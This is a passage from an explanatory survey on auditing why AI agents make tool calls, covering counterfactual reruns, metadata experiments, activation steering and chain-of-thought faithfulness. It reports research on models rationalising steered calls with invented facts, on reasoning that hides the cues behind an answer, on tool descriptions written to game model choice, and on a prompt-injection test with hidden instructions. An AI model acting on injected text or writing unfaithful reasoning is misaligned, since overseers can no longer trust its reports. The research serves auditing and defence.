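In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure influence by revealing the context to the model piece by piece and recording how much each piece raises the model's probability of taking the action the agent took. Then they remove single sentences from the most important pieces. In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund. In a log, that refund would look like ordinary customer service, but the measurement pointed to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores.

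Qian and colleagues tested the method on only eight runs, and it needs access to the model's probabilities. The order of the context probably affects the result too. If two pieces carry the same information, the method will tend to credit the earlier one. For the bracket, that would favour the tool description over the database row.

The link names in provenance graphs can easily make exposure look like influence. In W3C's *PROV DM*, the data model behind PROV-AGENT, "wasInformedBy" means that one activity used something that another produced. In the standard's example, a driver's payment of a speeding fine is informed by a government agency's traffic enforcement. The "wasInformedBy" links in the metal printer's graph therefore record only exposure. The standard defines even "influence" weakly, as "the capacity of an entity, activity, or agent to have an effect".

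*Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) examines what happens if an auditor follows such links anyway. Under a formal definition of cause, every actual cause in the graph has a link, but many links don't correspond to a cause. Following every link therefore gives a list that includes all the causes in the graph but may include far too many other candidates. The list is still useful, because a complete record of the context can rule reasons out. For example, if the row for bracket 16 never reached the model, the auditor can rule out reason A.

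### When one change isn't enough

A decision basis is defined by what would have changed the action, so an auditor can test for it by experiment. But changing one feature at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the row and the remark would each have been enough to make the agent choose a rate of 5. Deleting either one alone leaves the rate at 5, so neither seems to matter, but deleting both changes the rate to 7.

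Cheney uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of cause, which handles this case by allowing other features to change during the test. Without the remark, the row makes the difference between 5 and 7, so the row counts as a cause. The remark counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with the reverse case, in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. If a tester keeps one step wrong while varying the other, each step seems fully responsible, and the blame adds up to about 200%. Shah averages each step's effect over many combinations of the other steps, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In an artificial example with a known answer, the two steps that caused the failure scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a step that didn't contribute scored about zero. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples.

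The basis also depends on which part of the action the auditor asks about. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent called the cancellation tool, while the customer's original request explains why it used that reservation number. In the bracket job, the failed result of 148 megapascals probably explains why the agent ran a second simulation, but it doesn't explain why the rate was 5.

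Liu and colleagues built a system that finds the relevant source in the visible history, and it was right for 64.5% of questions. They don't claim to find causes inside the model.

### Would a richer log settle the question?

One objection is that this argument applies only to logs that record little, and more detailed logs do help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested how well a language model could find faults in systems of several agents. With the full record, the model named the right agent in 62% of cases and the right step in 28%, compared with 51% and 16% when it had only the agents' outputs. A transcript of the bracket job would likewise show whether the agent had seen the row for bracket 16, and the agent's written reasoning might mention the row.

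But a transcript that contains both the row and the remark leaves both as possible reasons for the call. A better reader may make a better guess, but a guess can't replace the missing test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how a large collection of logs can mislead. The paper examines a safety test in which attackers hid malicious instructions in the material that agents read. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack worked, the agent had received the instructions in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the instructions that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data were compatible with no difference between delivery routes.

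Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure to support the claim with an experiment, or with a method that experiments have validated. The experimenter restores the run to a saved point, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. Anthropic has used reruns from saved transcripts, known as resampling, to investigate incidents involving its own models.

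The saved state must be complete, which is hard to ensure. In a test with a scripted program in place of a model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states whose hashes matched. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continued differently from the original run, and at a failure rate of 20% the number rose to 20. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored it, all 24 continued as the original run had.

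Models that run on a provider's servers add more variation, since they can give different answers to identical inputs even at temperature 0. An auditor therefore has to run both the original and the edited version many times and compare how often each action occurs. This alone is reason to keep detailed logs, because an auditor can't rerun a decision unless its context was saved.

### Human decisions and their audits

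Courts and inspectors judge people's decisions without access to their brains, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, found that explanations legally required of people typically cover whether and how certain factors affected a decision, including whether changing a factor would have changed the outcome and why two similar cases ended differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) applies the same idea to a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have accepted one with £45,000. This shows how the decision depends on an outside fact without describing the algorithm's internal logic.

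This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an audit must decode a model's internal workings, which the counterfactual definition of decision basis doesn't require either. But it doesn't show that a tool-call log can identify the reason for a call, because human audits rarely rely on a list of actions. Investigators question people, read their letters and compare their treatment of similar cases. They can still get the reasons wrong because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. Vispute and Kadam defend agents' self-reports by comparing them to doctors' case notes, which are useful despite this weakness. The comparison seems fair, as long as the auditor treats the self-reports as testimony.

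An agent is in one way easier to examine than a person, because an investigator can rerun it with one fact changed and no memory of the first attempt. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) proposes something close to this for automated decision-makers such as self-driving cars, starting from the record of a harmful decision and asking what the program would have done in other circumstances. The rerun may not stay possible, because a provider could retire the model before a fault, such as a cracked bracket, appears.

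An agent's intentions may still be knowable even if the argument is right. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define intention and use the definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. The definition relies on causal models, which describe what would happen under different conditions, while a log of one run records only what happened under the conditions of that run.

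### Audits that need only the action

Many audits don't need to establish why an agent made a call. If a factory requires a simulation result below 120 megapascals before anyone saves a cooling rate, the log for bracket 17 shows that the agent complied, whatever led it to choose a rate of 5. A log can also show whether an agent kept to a spending limit or opened a forbidden file. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to strict liability, under which someone who causes an injury is liable regardless of why they acted. They also observe that explanations take time and effort, so society doesn't demand one for every decision.

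The objection succeeds completely for rules of this kind, and a reliable tool-call log may be all an auditor needs. But the objection fails when the rule concerns reasons. For example, an employer may hold an applicant's age on file for pension purposes but be forbidden to use it in hiring. A log showing that the agent opened the file can't establish whether the age affected the decision.

The right repair also depends on the agent's reason. If the agent took 5 from the tool's description, it may give every part that rate, thick or thin, until someone rewrites the remark in the description. If it copied 5 from the row for bracket 16, the remark is harmless and the engineers should look at how the agent uses old results. If it halves any rate that fails, editing the remark or the row would change nothing.

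## Controlled experiments on what makes a model choose a tool

Rerunning the bracket agent without the remark about a typical cooling rate would be a small controlled experiment. Researchers have run many thousands of such tests on simpler choices. They give a model a request and two or more tools that could handle it, change one thing about one tool, and count how often the model's choice changes. If everything else stays the same and the shift in choices is too large to be chance, the change to the tool caused it.

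Almost all of these experiments are about which tool a model calls, or whether it calls one at all. They can help explain why an agent used one simulation server instead of another, but they are less useful for explaining why it asked for a rate of 5 instead of 7.

### A sentence that multiplied a tool's use

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment of this type, reported in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They took questions from a public benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and gave the model two copies of that tool. The copies differed only in their descriptions and in a digit at the end of the name. The researchers edited one description by adding a sentence that called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged models to call it "whenever possible". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original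 in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one.

An auditor can't assume that a phrase that swayed one model also swayed another. A claim that the tool was "actively maintained" made GPT-4.1 use it about four times as often as the original, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used it less than twice as often. Mentioning a famous company or person increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9% to 44% and made almost no difference to Qwen's.

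Faghih and colleagues also tested two copies of a tool with identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 used the first one on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen never used the second correctly. They ran every comparison in both orders to keep this preference from distorting the other results, and most later experimenters have done something similar.

### Preferences among real services

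Models also have strong preferences among real services that do the same job. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five interchangeable online services, for tasks such as weather forecasting or translation, and generated 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times on each model, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

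To measure a model's bias, they compared its choices with an even split:

bias = ½ × Σ |P_i − 1/K|

Here K is the number of services and P_i is the share of calls that went to service i. Suppose a model sends 60% of its calls to one of five services and 10% to each of the others. An even split would be 20% each, so the first service is 40 points above it and the other four are each 10 points below. These differences add up to 80 points, and half of that is 40 points, or a bias of 0.4. This means 40% of the calls would have to move to other services to make the split even. The seven models in the study scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The same formula gave scores from 0.17 to 0.50 when applied to positions on the list instead of services. Position mattered most in groups where no service stood out.

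Blankenstein and colleagues then replaced parts of the metadata with random text for two of the models. Scrambling the services' descriptions shifted more calls between services than scrambling their names. The best predictor of a service's popularity was how closely its description resembled the request, but even with six other features added, a linear model explained less than 40% of the variation.

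Some of the remaining preference may come from training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a later open model from Alibaba, further on text full of one service's metadata. On the same prompts as before, the model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8% of the calls in its group. Even a perfect record of the context wouldn't reveal a cause like this, because it is in the model itself.

### Changing one metadata field at a time

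*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) reports the most detailed experiment on MCP metadata. Li, Qiao and Gao first examined the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools and found that tools with the same name often take different parameters. The 169 tools named `send_email`, for example, had 78 different sets of parameters. A schema is meant to tell a model how to call a tool, and they tested whether it also affects which tool the model calls.

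The researchers built sets of two, three or five equivalent tools that differed in only one of four fields: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameter schema. For names and schemas, they compared a common form with a less common one, and for descriptions, a version that explained the parameters with a brief one. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. For each of five tasks, they used 50 requests that did not name any server or tool. They rotated the tools' positions in the list and recorded which one the model called, without running it.

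To separate the effect of a field from the effect of position, Li and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard statistical method for choices among a fixed set of options:

Pr(the model picks tool i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(β·x_j + γ_j)

The formula gives each tool a score and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The variable x_i is 1 if tool i has the common form (or the fuller description) and 0 if it doesn't, so β measures how much that feature raises the score. The term γ_i measures how much being in position i raises the score compared with being in the last position. The three fields that are the same for every tool cancel out.

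Suppose there are two tools and that β and γ for the first position are both 2 (these numbers are invented). If the tool with the common schema comes second, the scores are equal and each tool has a 50% chance of being chosen. If it comes first, it has both advantages, so the scores are 4 and 0 and its chance is exp(4) / (exp(4) + 1), or about 98%. A researcher who always put this tool first would wrongly attribute the whole effect to the schema.

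The schemas had the largest and most consistent effects. When a schema's effect was statistically clear, the median β was 3.82, which multiplies the odds of choosing a tool by about 46. For server names the median was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about 4. The table shows how many models leaned towards the common schema when there were three tools:

| Task | Common schema | Less common schema | Models leaning towards the common one |
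|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | `to`, `subject`, `body` | `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | 5 of 5 |
| Get the weather | `location` | `input` | 5 of 5 |
| Report an issue on GitHub | `owner`, `repo`, `title`, `body` | One object, `params_dict` | 5 of 5 |
| Place an order | `customer_id`, `item_id`, `quantity` | One object, `create_order_requests` | 4 of 5 |
| Propose a code change on GitHub | `owner` and `repo` as separate fields | One field, `repository` | 5 of 5, or 4 of 5 if the request gave a combined path |

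Some of these preferences are sensible. In the GitHub issue task, the models chose a tool with separate fields in 93% to 100% of trials, but the schema with `params_dict` didn't list what belonged inside the object. The order task is a fairer test of grouping because both schemas listed the same fields, and DeepSeek showed no clear preference there.

The fuller descriptions also made a tool more likely to be chosen, and no model clearly preferred the brief ones when Li and colleagues pooled the three-tool trials. Tool and server names rarely mattered. In two-tool trials of the order task where only the tools' or servers' names differed, all five models picked the first tool listed in 92% to 100% of cases.

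Models may rely more on a parameter's name, such as `to`, than on its description. This could explain why Li and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with *BiasBusters*, where scrambling only the parameters had the least effect on Gemini. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the description of each parameter, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and arrangement.

### Why `recipient_id` lost to `to`

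Two of the follow-up tests compared email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose it in 1% to 10% of trials. When it used `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%, close to an even split. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models weren't simply matching words.

Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an account number, while the request supplied an email address. The penalty nearly vanished when both tools had the same written explanation of the field, which supports this suggestion. They note that they measured only the models' choices, so they are inferring how the models interpreted the name.

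The wording of the request mattered too. For the code-change task, some requests gave the repository's owner and name separately, and others gave them as one path. Every model's preference for separate fields was weaker when the request gave one path, and Qwen's preference reversed. The log therefore has to include both the request and the schema.

Another test, a control, offered two tools with the same fields, except that one also had an optional `cc` field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose the tool with `cc` about half the time and mostly took whichever tool came first. When the request asked for a copy, which only that tool could send, all five models chose it in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Position and wording therefore had little effect when the models could easily tell that one tool was unsuitable.

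But the control failed when the researchers also renamed `to` as `recipient_id` in the tool with the `cc` field. GPT, Claude and DeepSeek then chose that tool in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they chose the tool that couldn't send a copy, even though the instruction explicitly asked for one.

Li and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could and set it to the minimum for Gemini. Agents often reason at length before they act, and the experiment can't show whether that would weaken these effects. The models in *BiasBusters* wrote a short chain of thought before each call and were still biased, so a little reasoning probably doesn't remove the bias. Li and colleagues also used only single-message requests in English, written by another model, with no earlier tool results in the context.

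### Praise and numeric limits

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested tool descriptions with added praise but no added information, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and showed the models every pair of tools in both orders.

Adding four kinds of praise at once raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, did no better than a single superlative. On types of task that Wang had held back until the analysis was final, the combined praise raised the share by 35 and 31 points, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect.

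Praise sometimes also led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the weaker tool didn't cover the right region or language, neither model ever picked it. When the tool had a numeric limit that was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, the file was 300 MB and the tools were limited to 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang noticed the difference between numeric limits and other limits only after seeing the data, so that difference needs a new test.

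Putting the limits in separate labelled fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly in 84% of trials when the limits were in ordinary sentences without praise beside them.

With identical descriptions, the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite preference in an earlier, exploratory experiment with other models, picking the first of two neutral tools only 21% of the time. Nano's preference also switched to the second tool when praise appeared beside a limit that was too small. An auditor can't correct for list order by subtracting a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and on what the list contains.

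Wang describes the main results as provisional, because independent raters hadn't yet confirmed that every praise phrase was free of factual claims.

### Tools built as traps

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, looked for specific weaknesses by planting unsuitable tools among suitable ones. They call these canary tools, and each of the six types is wrong in a different way:

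- A semantic decoy has a similar name to the right tool, but its description reveals that it returns old stored data.
- A parameter trap requires something the agent can't supply, such as a password-like key.
- A capability mirage boasts of powers that the task doesn't need.
- A prerequisite trap requires a login that its description doesn't mention.
- A temporal decoy has an outdated year or version in its label.
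- A granularity trap covers only one special case, such as the weather in a single city.

Eight models worked on 120 tasks in 8,640 runs, with 12 genuine tools from five MCP servers. In the main condition, each task came with the canary types the researchers had assigned to it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most resistant model, sent an average of 1.0% of a task's calls to canaries, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B sent 37.8%. A higher price or a newer version didn't guarantee resistance. GPT-4.1 had the highest rate of any hosted model, at 31.1%.

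The capability mirage was the trap that most often misled the six hosted models, in 21.6% of the tasks that included one. For instance, when asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of the ordinary `convert_units`. Each of the other trap types misled hosted models in fewer than 10% of tasks, but most of them often misled the small open models.

Anand and Chattaraj repeated the test with milder wording to check whether the strongest models had avoided the canaries just by recognising telltale phrases such as "research-grade". The average rate at which the three top-tier models chose canaries barely changed, going from 7.9% to 7.5%. GPT-4.1 chose fewer mirages, 49.2% instead of 57.9%, probably because the boastful wording had made them more attractive.

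Anand and Chattaraj argue that the type of canary an agent calls reveals which kind of reasoning failed. The type is more informative than a record of a wrong choice, but it doesn't fully identify the cause. The mirages had both a new name and a new description, so the test can't show whether GPT-4.1 responded to the word "advanced" in the name or to the claims in the description. How often GPT-4.1 called a mirage also depended on the other tools listed. When every task included all six types of canary, it called the mirage in 28.6% of tasks, about half as often as before.

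In the researchers' early runs, the stronger models detected obvious placeholder results from the tools and stopped working on the task. The models continued normally only after the researchers wrote realistic results. Anyone who reruns an agent to test it could face the same problem.

### The decision to call a tool, inside the model

Experimenters with access to a model's internals can change its state directly instead of changing its prompt. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses these vectors to study whether a model calls a tool or answers in words. This matters for an audit because a tool-call log has no entry when a model decides not to call a tool.

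They found that changing one verb was often enough to reverse the decision. Asked to "write" a function, Qwen3-8B would start a tool call, but asked to "discuss" the same function, it would answer in prose. The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the verb, and kept only pairs in which the change of verb had this effect. With 300 of the pairs, they calculated a tool-call vector:

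μ = average of (h_action − h_discussion)

Here h_action and h_discussion are the model's internal vectors for the two prompts in a pair, taken at layer 24 at the last position before the reply begins. Subtracting one from the other cancels much of what the prompts share and leaves mainly the difference associated with calling a tool.

On the other 200 pairs, adding μ to the model's state made it start a tool call on every "discuss" prompt, where it had made none before. Subtracting μ stopped every call on the "write" prompts. The vector came from coding tasks, but it also worked for web searches, database queries and emails once the researchers adjusted its length.

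The model's chance of starting a tool call depended on the instructions surrounding the request, which included the host's role instructions, the tool schemas and a template showing the format of a call. With all of them present and a neutral verb, the chance was 85%. Without the template, it was almost zero. With only the template, it was nearly 100%, even for verbs like "discuss". Gong and colleagues conclude that the prompt creates a tendency to call tools and that verbs like "discuss" suppress it. When they switched off the five internal features that suppressed calls most, the model started a call on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.

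The vector had a weaker effect on Qwen3-8B in long, realistic conversations with thousands of words of context and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls, and adding it started a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in words. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Across the seven models in the study, subtraction stopped 36.7% to 97.0% of calls, and addition started a call in 7.5% to 92.0% of turns. The vector influences the decision in these conversations, but other parts of the model's state must often matter too.

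In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a similar vector by a different method. They ranked thousands of ordinary questions by how likely the model was to begin with a tool call. The vector is the model's average state on the most likely questions minus its average state on the least likely. Subtracting enough of it stopped all tool calls in five open models. Adding it raised the rate to 100% in four of them and from 7% to 82% in the fifth, Qwen3-4B. The extra calls mostly went to the appropriate tool, such as a search engine for factual questions, which suggests that deciding to call a tool is at least partly separate from choosing which one.

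### The choice of tool, inside the model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied that second choice. For each tool, they averaged the model's internal state over two or three requests that needed it. To switch a model from tool A to tool B, they added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to its internal state. Across the eight open models they tested, the model then named tool B in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without the change.

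The method worked less well on real tools. On one collection, it usually moved the call to the right subject area, such as finance, but reached the exact tool only about a third of the time. It never switched a call between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors were nearly the same. The method is therefore weakest on choices between very similar tools, where an auditor would need it most because those choices were the easiest to sway in the metadata experiments.

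Wu and colleagues also tried to control the value of an argument and failed. In the bracket case, their technique might redirect a call from `run_thermal_sim` to `save_result`, but there is no evidence that it could change a rate of 5 to 7 or explain why the agent chose 5.

These studies show that particular internal states can cause or prevent a tool call, but they don't by themselves show which words in the context produced such a state in an earlier run. Gong and colleagues could connect the tool-call vector to the verb and the template because they had varied both. An auditor would also need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't normally give to customers. For most agents, the practical test is still to change the context and run the model again.

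### What a log has to keep for such tests

To repeat one of these experiments on a real decision, an auditor needs the complete tool list as the model received it, including the tools it didn't call. In the email experiment by Li and colleagues, Gemini chose a tool with a fuller description more often when it was the only one of three that had one, but less often when two of the three did. An auditor with only the chosen tool's description couldn't tell which case applied.

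Saved copies of the servers' `tools/list` replies aren't quite enough, because the host merges them before the model receives them. The host decides the order of the tools and may join each server's name to its tools' names, as in the experiment. The log should therefore contain the exact text the model received, along with the host's own instructions and format template, none of which appear in an MCP message. This needn't take much space if the host stores each version of the list once and puts only its hash in each call's entry.

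The log should also record the exact version of the model. Blankenstein and colleagues found unusually large differences between some DeepSeek runs, but the differences disappeared when they repeated the experiment. They had used a general address that always leads to the latest model, and the company had updated the model between runs without notice. An auditor who reran an old decision through such an address could mistake a change of model for an effect of the edited text. The log should include the model's settings too, particularly the temperature and whether extended reasoning was on.

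Suppose the factory has two equivalent simulation servers and the agent picked the one that uses a coarse mesh. An auditor with the full tool list and the same model could rerun the decision 50 times in the original order and 50 times with the two tools swapped. If the agent chose the coarse tool 46 times when it came first and 5 times when it came second, its position largely explains the choice. If the agent chose it about 46 times in both orders, the auditor should test the names, descriptions and schemas next.

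Wang recommends that tool directories randomise the order of their listings so that no provider benefits from being first. If a host did the same with its tools and logged the order each time, its ordinary records would provide some experimental evidence without any reruns. An auditor could compare thousands of calls to measure how much position affected the model's choices, but still couldn't establish the reason for any single call.

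Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice of tool away from the model. In their design, a small model lists the tools that can do the job, and ordinary software picks one at random. The small model almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. If the host logged the small model's list and the random draw, the auditor would know that the agent used one suitable tool rather than another by chance.

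## Experiments on whether the model's written reasoning explains its tool calls

Many agents write out their reasoning before each call, and a host can store it with the rest of the transcript. In the bracket job, the model might have written "148 is over the limit, and the tool lists 5 °C per minute as typical, so try that." An auditor who finds this sentence may still need to do reruns, because it is useful as an explanation only if it describes what produced the call, and experiments show that such sentences often leave something out.

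### Faithfulness and the planted-cue test

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the model's action. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the text to detect what they are looking for. A reader may find a faithful text too technical to judge, or may find a useful warning in an unfaithful one.

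The standard test of faithfulness plants an influence and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a hint that a particular answer is right.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to match the cue.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

If a cue changed the model's answer but the written reasoning gives only other grounds, it has left out a cause. *Mind the GAP* (2026) recounts two well-known early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that chains of thought can be systematically unfaithful. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%.

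### Influences that arrive through a tool

Those early tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but an MCP agent gets much of its information from tool results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the hint's location matters. They wrote scenarios that call for a judgement, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and added either a plain summary of the user's leanings or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result.

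The researchers ran 5,100 samples on 15 open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and run. They counted a case only if the model took no firm position without the cue. They also set a stricter standard than mentioning the cue, because the reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Three rates summarise the results:

- The cue-following rate is the share of all cued answers that match the preference.
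- The verbalized commitment rate is the share of those matching answers whose reasoning states the decision to tailor.
- The unverbalized adoption rate is the share of all cued answers that match the preference without stating the decision.

The third rate follows from the other two:

unverbalized adoption = cue-following × (1 − verbalized commitment)

Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the cue, and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 10 of those 50. The first two rates are 0.5 and 0.2, so unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. In 40 of the 100 transcripts, the answer matches the user's preference and the reasoning contains no statement that the model tailored it.

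All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference in verbalized commitment ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo's difference is so large partly because it rarely followed cues from tools at all. But unverbalized adoption, in which a model follows a cue without saying so, was also higher for tool results on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Models stated their decisions less often with raw material than with summaries, even when they rated the two as about equally clear.

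For bracket 17, the database row that recorded a rate of 5 for bracket 16 would have reached the agent as a tool result in raw form, the combination that models disclosed least. So if the reasoning didn't mention the row, an auditor could not conclude that the row had no influence.

Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves and let the model continue from the result, so they tested what models wrote after a call, not why a model would choose one. The rates also depend on which AI model judged the reasoning. With a second judge, the count of stated decisions was higher for every model, but the main differences remained.

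Asking for better disclosure had mixed effects. One version of the instructions required the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. With these instructions, the gap in unverbalized adoption between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models got worse at disclosing cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning had little effect.

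The researchers also asked another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random tailored answer above a random untailored one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Given the context, the answer and the reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Including the reasoning raised its score by 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, but made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker detector, scored slightly higher with the reasoning in both cases.

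### What a model's internal state reveals before it reasons

A planted cue can show that the reasoning omitted a cause of the action. The model may also choose an action first and write the reasoning afterwards. To study this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the task or the action from the model's internal state.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (May 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues used a probe to predict whether a task needed a tool. They built tasks ranging from easy sums to arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented facts. They had the model answer each task without tools, and labelled the tasks it failed as needing one. The probe read the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, and scored an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

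The label records whether the model could do the task alone, not whether it later called a tool. The probe therefore shows that information about the need for a tool is present before any reasoning, but not that the model has already made its choice or that the reasoning that follows is false. That reasoning could still accurately describe how the model used the information to reach the right decision.

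Sun and colleagues argue that models' reasoning about whether a tool is needed is largely superficial, because their probe was more accurate than the models' written assessments. This is evidence that the models assess themselves poorly, but it doesn't test whether the reasoning affects the call. Another result suggests that written text does affect tool calls. They used the probe to choose each response's opening, either a statement that the model could manage alone or "I need to use a tool for this question." This cut tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

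Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, come closer to the auditor's question because they predicted what the model would do. Before two small reasoning models had written a word, a probe could predict whether they would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90. Some of this success may come from easy cases, in which the probe could do well just by detecting whether any available tool suited the request.

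The researchers then changed the models' internal state to push them towards or away from a tool call, much as Gong and colleagues had done with their tool-call vector. At the strongest setting, the change reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. A vector from an unrelated task did not reverse any decisions.

For an auditor, the most troubling part is the reasoning the models wrote after a reversal. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With the push, it wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted the song, that `set_volume` was the available tool, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in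 which a push made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the reasoning included made-up facts or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

An auditor who read the "Baby Shark" transcript would find a fluent explanation that never mentions the real cause. This shows that models can rationalise a choice that something else caused, but it doesn't show how often they do so without interference. The interference also failed to change some decisions.

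### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Other experiments suggest that some decisions take shape while the model reasons. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) predicted when a model would call a tool even though none of those available suited the request. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, a probe at the end of the prompt had an average precision of 0.083, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. The opposite mistake, failing to call a tool that the task needed, was already fairly predictable from the prompt.

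These results and those of the early probes could both hold if most requests make the right choice obvious from the start, while some mistakes arise during the reasoning. Incident investigators mostly deal with mistakes, so the reasoning may be more useful to them than the early-probe results suggest. Ke and colleagues also warn that a signal that predicts a decision needn't cause it. When they altered the neurons their probe relied on most, the effect was no clearer than in control tests.

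Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed single decisions from start to finish in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. The average probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 at the start of the reasoning to 0.92 at the end.

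The agent's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the agent committed to a move in the text. In almost all of them, the preference had settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before that point (a token is a word or part of a word). The reasoning was therefore partly a cause of the choice and partly an afterthought. An auditor who reads only the closing sentences, where the agent announces its choice, may be reading the part that influenced the choice least.

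### Reasoning that the task depends on

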